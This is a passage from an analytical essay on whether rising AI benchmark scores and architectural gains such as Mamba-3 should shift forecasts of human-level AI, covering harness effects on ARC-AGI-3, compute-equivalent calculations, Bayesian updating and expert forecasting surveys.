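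*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best frontier model at the benchmark's release scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, which came out soon afterwards. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This is the score to compare with the earlier ones, because the harness treats all companies' models alike.

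Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, called the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had argued for this kind of setup in July, after an earlier model did badly, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6 percent with the Standard harness and 98.4 percent with the Provider Adapter, a difference of about 60 points for the same network.

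One can argue that either figure is fairer. People playing a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test that discards a model's reasoning handicaps the model. But a harness that suits one company's models makes it harder to compare them with others. Whichever figure is fairer, the difference between them is large enough that a score should not be read as a property of the network alone, let alone of its architecture.

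Mathematics scores rose about as quickly. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. The best model solved about 5 percent of them when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different sets because Epoch AI had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Its corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. The correction can't account for most of the rise, but it shows that even specialists can make mistakes in a test this difficult.

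### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived referred to the same model. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, is not claiming AGI, even with a score of 99.9 percent.

The foundation takes this position because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and designs each version of ARC-AGI to test something that people find easy and AI systems do not. When it announced plans for the third version, the team wrote, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*). A low score would therefore show that AGI is absent, while a high score shows only that this gap has closed, and others may remain.

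Astra did close much of the gap. ARC Prize found that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and that it wrote down the games' rules in a compact shorthand of its own and used them to plan. This is evidence of fast learning as well as skill, because the games were new to the model. But the games take place on small grids, give an exact response to every move and end when the player wins. Someone learning to run a hospital ward gets vague and delayed feedback, has to deal with other people and can't start over.

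### Extrapolating from the scores

One reason to take the trend seriously is that people have often underestimated it. In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau wrote that language models had still not reached human-level accuracy on ARC-AGI after six years, and cited Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.9 percent on the second version as an example. Five months later, that version was saturated. ARC Prize then took scores below 1 percent on the third version as a sign of how far AI systems were from human adaptability, and within six months Astra had reached 62.7 percent. People who now cite a hard test as proof that human-level AI is distant will probably see it saturated sooner than they expect.

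Scores on very different tests also tend to rise together, as one would expect if the models were becoming more able in general. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists results for Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. It scored 69.9 percent on a software engineering test, against 56.3 for its predecessor. On a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6 to 64.9 percent, and Anthropic says the model also improved on tasks it never explicitly trained for. The language model beat most systems built to control robots, which would be unlikely if developers were only drilling their models for each test.

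However, scores on different tests are only loosely linked. In the same list, GPT-6 Astra leads Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by about 4 points in software engineering and 3 in scientific work, but trails it by more than 12 in business workflows. A model can improve overall and still be much better at some skills than others, and a company that wants to replace a whole job needs it to be good enough at every skill the job requires.

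The history of ARC-AGI also supports the argument against extrapolation. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which reports these results, treats scores below 5 percent as probably noise. When models had mastered ARC-AGI-2, they scored less than 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who had extrapolated scores on either earlier test to 100 percent would have predicted when models would saturate it, but learned little about the abilities that the next test required.

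Developers also work towards the tests, which they can do without cheating by training on similar tasks, choosing the reasoning setting that scores best and writing software to organize the model's work. The Decoder attributes the saturation of the first two ARC-AGI versions largely to such software, although it adds that real advances in the models were also necessary. Reported figures can also be wrong. The Next Web found that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after launching Astra. Better scores don't always make a model more useful, either. thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. That is one user's opinion, but it concerns practical usefulness, which a benchmark average can miss.

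The broad rise in scores is strong evidence that frontier models are becoming more capable, but weak evidence about how much they still lack. A percentage score shows only how much of one particular test a model gets right. Nobody knows how many more tests it would take to cover nearly all the mental work people do, or whether the hardest parts of that work are also the hardest to test.

To test whether Mamba's gains bring AI closer to human ability, someone could train two large models that differ only in architecture, give both the same reinforcement learning and compare them on tasks that take a person days. The comparison of Olmo Hybrid with a closely matched Transformer is a step in that direction, but the models had only 7 billion parameters and the tests were much easier than a day's work.

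## How far an architectural gain should move a forecast

Forecasts of human-level AI are given as dates or probabilities, so a lead in perplexity or test accuracy has to be translated before it can be used to adjust one. One way is to estimate the lead's compute-equivalent gain, and then how long developers usually take to increase their compute by that much.

### Mamba-3's lead in weeks and months

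Lahoti and colleagues don't make this conversion, but their published scores are enough for a rough one. Their 880-million-parameter Transformer has a perplexity of 11.42 and averages 52.8 percent on the standard tests. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Transformer reaches 10.51 and 55.4 percent. Both models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so training compute rose in proportion to the number of parameters, by a factor of 1.5/0.88, or 1.70.

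In terms of loss, that step is worth ln 11.42 − ln 10.51, or 0.083. Mamba-3 MIMO's lead of 0.026 over the larger Transformer is 31 percent of the step. Because each equal fall in loss takes a multiple of the compute, 31 percent of the step corresponds to 1.70 raised to the power 0.31:

1.70^(0.026/0.083) ≈ 1.18

In accuracy, the step is 2.6 points and the lead is 2.2:

1.70^(2.2/2.6) ≈ 1.57

A Transformer would therefore need about 18 percent more compute to match Mamba-3 MIMO's perplexity, and about 57 percent more to match its test scores. The training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. At that rate, training compute grows 18 percent in about six weeks (ln 1.18/ln 4.1 years) and 57 percent in just under four months. The table gives the same calculation for the other two versions.

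| Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Gain by perplexity | Gain by accuracy | Time for compute to grow as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 1.10 | 1.23 | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | 1.18 | 1.57 | 6 to 17 weeks |

Roughly two years passed between Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, and in two years compute grows about 17-fold at the same rate.

These figures are uncertain because only two models determine the slope and the tests are noisy. If the Transformer's true improvement between the two sizes were 3.6 points instead of 2.6, the gain measured by accuracy would be about 1.4, and if it were 1.6 points, the gain would be about 2.1. MIMO also performs more arithmetic per token. If its training run used 18 percent more compute than the Transformer's, the gain measured by perplexity would disappear.

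The same calculation gives a gain by perplexity of 1.09 at 440 million parameters and 1.16 at 880 million, but this apparent growth might disappear if the training text increased along with the parameters, as it normally would with a larger budget. When the amount of text is fixed, as it was here, each further increase in size improves the Transformer less, so a constant lead in loss corresponds to a larger multiple of compute.

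The conversion also leaves out the cost of running the model, where Mamba saves the most. A forecast of when AI could do a job affordably should count that saving separately.

Olmo Hybrid is a better guide to what a developer might gain today, since its training run was more than 200 times as large. Its gains of about 1.5 to 2 times equal three and a half to six months of growth in compute. That is useful to a company, but it moves a forecast of 2040 to 2039 at the earliest, and only if the forecaster had not already allowed for such improvements.

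### What a gain says about the state of the field

A new architecture might also be evidence of something larger than the compute it saves, such as how close researchers are to the ideas that human-level AI requires. The standard way to weigh such evidence is Bayes' rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result if near)/P(result if not near)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If a result is about equally likely whether or not human-level AI is near, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should hardly change, however impressive the result is as engineering.

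Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, or odds of 0.3/0.7, about 0.43. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| | Another small gain this year | A tenfold gain that grows with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if human-level AI is near | 90% | 10% |
| Probability if it is not near | 85% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 5 |
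| Forecast if it happens | 31% | 68% |
| Forecast if it does not happen | 22% | 28% |

A small architectural gain should barely raise the estimated chance that human-level AI is near, because such gains are likely whether or not it is. Many groups work on alternatives to the Transformer, each tries many designs, and researchers mostly publish the designs that outperform existing ones. Even if human-level AI were fifty years away, someone would probably still release a Mamba-4 with slightly better scores.

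As the last row shows, a year without any progress on architecture would lower the forecast by 8 points because it would be surprising, while a year without a breakthrough is normal and would lower it by only 2.

Many small yearly gains add up to less evidence than they may seem to, because the gains aren't independent. If each year's gain were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, three of them would raise the forecast from 30 to 34 percent, and ten would raise it to 43 percent. But Mamba and Mamba-2 had already shown that an active research community can keep finding modest improvements, so another one in the third year was to be expected, and its ratio is even closer to 1.

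Much of the disagreement about architecture is about the second column. The ratio of 5 suits someone who believes that a better design for learning from text is the main thing missing. People who think Transformers are already good enough would expect no such breakthrough in many of the scenarios where human-level AI arrives early. They might put the probabilities at 4 and 2 percent, a ratio of 2, and raise their forecast from 30 to 46 percent. They would also have a separate reason to raise it a little, because a tenfold gain is worth about 20 months of growth in compute. Someone like Byrnes, who expects human-level AI to come from a different kind of algorithm, could reasonably assign the same probability in both cases and stay at 30 percent.

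A forecaster has to decide what a result would mean before seeing it, because afterward it is easy to find reasons why only a field on the verge of human-level AI could have produced it.

### Smooth trends in forecasting models

Many quantitative forecasts don't count architecture separately. They combine all software improvements into one number and multiply it by training compute to get effective compute, the amount older methods would have needed.

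Forecasters usually assume that efficiency grows by the same factor each year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study of several hundred language models that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over 11 years, that is about 2.5-fold a year. A model with this smooth trend spreads the Transformer's effect over the years before and after its arrival in 2017.

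A forecast that assumes 2.5-fold growth already includes gains like Mamba-3's. The trend would continue only if many such improvements occurred, so adding Mamba-3's 18 percent to it would count that gain twice. News should change the forecast only if it shows that software as a whole is improving faster or slower than the forecast assumed.

Nobody knows the rate of software progress well. Epoch AI's essay on the subject found estimates whose error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Researchers have mostly used one of two methods. Some pick a level of ability and plot the least compute a model needed to reach it each year, but the graph often has only a handful of models, and the method has occasionally produced absurd results such as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model to compute, ability and release date together. The essay's author had used the second method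 with a smooth exponential, and now points out that it treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this kind of mistake could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

Comparisons between individual models are narrower but easier to check. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU. The essay converts this difference into a software gain of two- to fivefold a year. This is good evidence that software improves quickly, though it doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of data.

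An older forecasting model shows where an architectural gain would enter a forecast. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes Epoch's Direct Approach, which uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The approach treats a model as good enough once a judge could hardly tell its long documents from those of a skilled person. The removable loss measures how easily the judge can tell them apart. If it is 0.01 per token, each token of human text adds an average of 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the judge's likelihood ratio, so the judge needs about 460 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1 that a person wrote the text. To pass over longer documents, the model needs a smaller removable loss, and the scaling law gives the compute required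 to reach it.

With Epoch's default inputs, the model gave a 70 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036. Those inputs extrapolated past trends and did not represent the staff's overall opinion. In a calculation like this, Mamba-3's gain of 1.18 would cut the compute requirement by about 15 percent. A larger scaling exponent would cut it much more, because the calculation extends the curve far beyond any existing model. The approach also assumes that imitating human text well enough is sufficient for transformative AI, and people who want a different kind of learning system reject that assumption.

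### Rare jumps

The alternative is to treat large architectural gains as separate events that arrive unpredictably. If they arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

1 − e^(−λt)

λ is hard to estimate because language modelling has had only one architectural jump of the relevant kind, from the LSTM to the Transformer, since deep learning took off in 2012. One jump in about 14 years suggests a rate of 1/14 per year and a 30 percent chance of another within five years. But one jump would also be unsurprising if the true rate were one in 30 years, which gives a 15 percent chance, or one in seven years, which gives 51 percent. Automated searches for new designs may raise the rate above anything in the historical record, or they may continue to find mostly small improvements.

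The two kinds of model can give quite different results for the same history. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Without that switch, the total gain falls from 22,000-fold to about 370-fold, and the yearly gain from 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold.

Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models and that physical compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year.

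| Assumption about software | Growth in effective compute | Time to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth 2.5-fold a year | About 10-fold a year | 3.0 years |
| 1.7-fold a year and no jump | About 7-fold a year | 3.5 years |
| 1.7-fold a year and a 60-fold jump at once | About 7-fold a year after the jump | 1.4 years |

The smooth model gives a single date. In the jump model, the most likely date is a little later, but a much earlier one is possible. A forecaster who takes jumps seriously should therefore widen the range of dates rather than just move it earlier. Adding jumps to a trend of 2.5-fold a year would be another case of double counting, because the Transformer helped to produce that trend.

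Even this version is too simple, because the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Its 60-fold gain was therefore not available to everyone in 2017, and a new design might also take years to show its full value. The sudden arrival Byrnes describes fits neither model, because the new system would not continue the old curve.

Whether jumps depend on scale matters greatly for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. Epoch AI describes a parameter called the returns to AI software R&D, which measures how much software progress comes from extra research effort. If it is above 1, better AI does enough additional research to keep progress accelerating, but if it is below 1, each round of improvement is weaker than the last and the acceleration fades. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1. If the most valuable improvements work only at large scale, automated researchers would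 still have to wait for enough chips to test and use them, which makes sustained acceleration less likely. Epoch AI considers this plausible but calls the evidence shaky.

### More than one route

A forecast should also add up the different ways in which human-level AI might arrive. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance within some period that language models, including hybrids, get there through scale and better training, and a 30 percent chance that a new kind of learning system does. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

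1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.58

The total chance is higher than the chance from either route alone, so evidence against one route lowers the total less than people often assume. If new results cut the chance for language models from 40 to 10 percent, the total would still be 37 percent. Evidence that language models have a permanent weakness is therefore not enough to show that human-level AI is far away.

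By the same arithmetic, if Mamba's progress raises the first route's probability from 40 to 41 percent, the total rises by only 0.7 points, because the second route would have succeeded anyway in some of the extra cases.

However, the success of both routes depends partly on the same conditions. Both need chips, money and skilled researchers, and both would benefit if AI took over more of the research. A war that interrupted chip production or a long legal pause would delay both. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be favourable, giving the routes 70 and 50 percent chances of success, or unfavourable, giving each a 10 percent chance. The averages are still 40 and 30 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 52 percent, instead of the 58 percent it would be if the routes were independent.

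Competition between the routes can have the opposite effect. If language models keep making money, companies have less reason to pay for a risky alternative. If language models stall, some researchers and chips become available for other ideas, though investors might lose interest in AI altogether. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

### What the AI Futures Project predicts

The group behind the AI 2027 scenario publishes some of the earliest dates for human-level AI, and it revises them often. Its model first predicts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody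 knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does.

They now prefer a method that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long the uplift minus 1 takes to double and extend that trend. For example, if the uplift is 1.5, the value that doubles is 0.5. After one doubling it is 1, so engineers work twice as fast, and after another it is 2, so they work three times as fast. They have also added a method that uses AI companies' revenue.

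Architecture is not a separate input. A better design would affect the uplift or revenue figures only by making AI more useful or cheaper, and the forecasters would not need to know that architecture was the reason. One advantage is that secret improvements inside a laboratory still count. But forecasters can't use the model to estimate how much later human-level AI would arrive if, say, hybrids had never worked.

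The dates moved a long way in 2026:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it. By July, a preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace nearer 75 percent.
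- In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, had given a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029.

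A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team, if that team had to work without AI. This is a narrower achievement than human-level AI. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The November change came from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. If METR is right about how much of the acceleration AI has caused, the company is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. The revision is large for one uncertain estimate, but a measured doubling in the overall pace of progress is much more relevant to a forecast than an 18 percent saving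 in a small model.

### What larger panels predict

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is far more cautious. Its survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so the answers could not take account of METR's later estimate. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists under the institute's demanding definition. The often-quoted median year of 2050 assumes that this happens, as do the experts' estimates of a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

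Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. AGI would then become more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because medians from many people don't combine exactly. The panel's superforecasters, people with strong records on other forecasting questions, also gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047.

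Asking what a panel will agree on avoids having to choose someone to judge the outcome, but it can cause confusion. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticized an earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The institute asked respondents what percentage of panelists would choose each description, then reported the answers as probabilities. A person who was certain that 30 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would appear to give rapid progress a 30 percent chance. The AGI question avoids this fault because respondents directly estimate the probability of a majority, but it still concerns people's judgments of AI as well as AI itself.

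Recent results suggest that the panel's near-term forecasts may be too slow. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at which a model succeeded 80 percent of the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. This is a reason to make the panel's forecasts for the next year or two earlier. It is weaker evidence about 2050, since the experts may be right that the last parts of human work are much harder than software tasks.

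Participants in the same panel twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months of rapid progress, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If nine months of news about all of AI moved the experts' average by a fifth of a level, a small gain from one architecture should move it much less.

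Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, uses another definition. Its question about the first general AI system requires a single system to pass a long Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, do well on written and programming tests, and assemble a model car from instructions. Any architecture would qualify. The assembly task makes the date depend partly on robotics, and a lead in text prediction is almost no evidence of progress there.

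### Which surveys ask about architecture

Two surveys of researchers address the subject more directly. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. According to AIMultiple, an industry research site, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely. That figure is a share of respondents, though people sometimes quote it as if experts had given AGI a 24 percent chance. It also has no date and covers only one route to AGI, so a respondent could think scaling unlikely to work and still expect a new idea to produce AGI by 2035.

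It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Hybrids of Mamba and attention were already in use in 2025, and so was reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A researcher who counted both as current might answer differently from one thinking of larger Transformers trained only to predict text. The result shows that most respondents thought more than scale would be needed, but it doesn't show that they thought a new architecture would be.

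An earlier survey, in 2022, covered 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AIMultiple reports that they named hardware costs, algorithmic progress and work on training data as the biggest influences on AI progress. Algorithmic progress includes better optimizers and training methods as well as new architectures, so this answer doesn't show how much weight the researchers gave to architectures alone either.

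The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of highlights leaves out the answers. It would be more direct to ask each forecaster for two AGI dates, one assuming that a design with a better scaling exponent than the Transformer's appears by 2028 and one assuming that none does. The difference between the dates would show how much experts think architecture matters, which a single date can't show.
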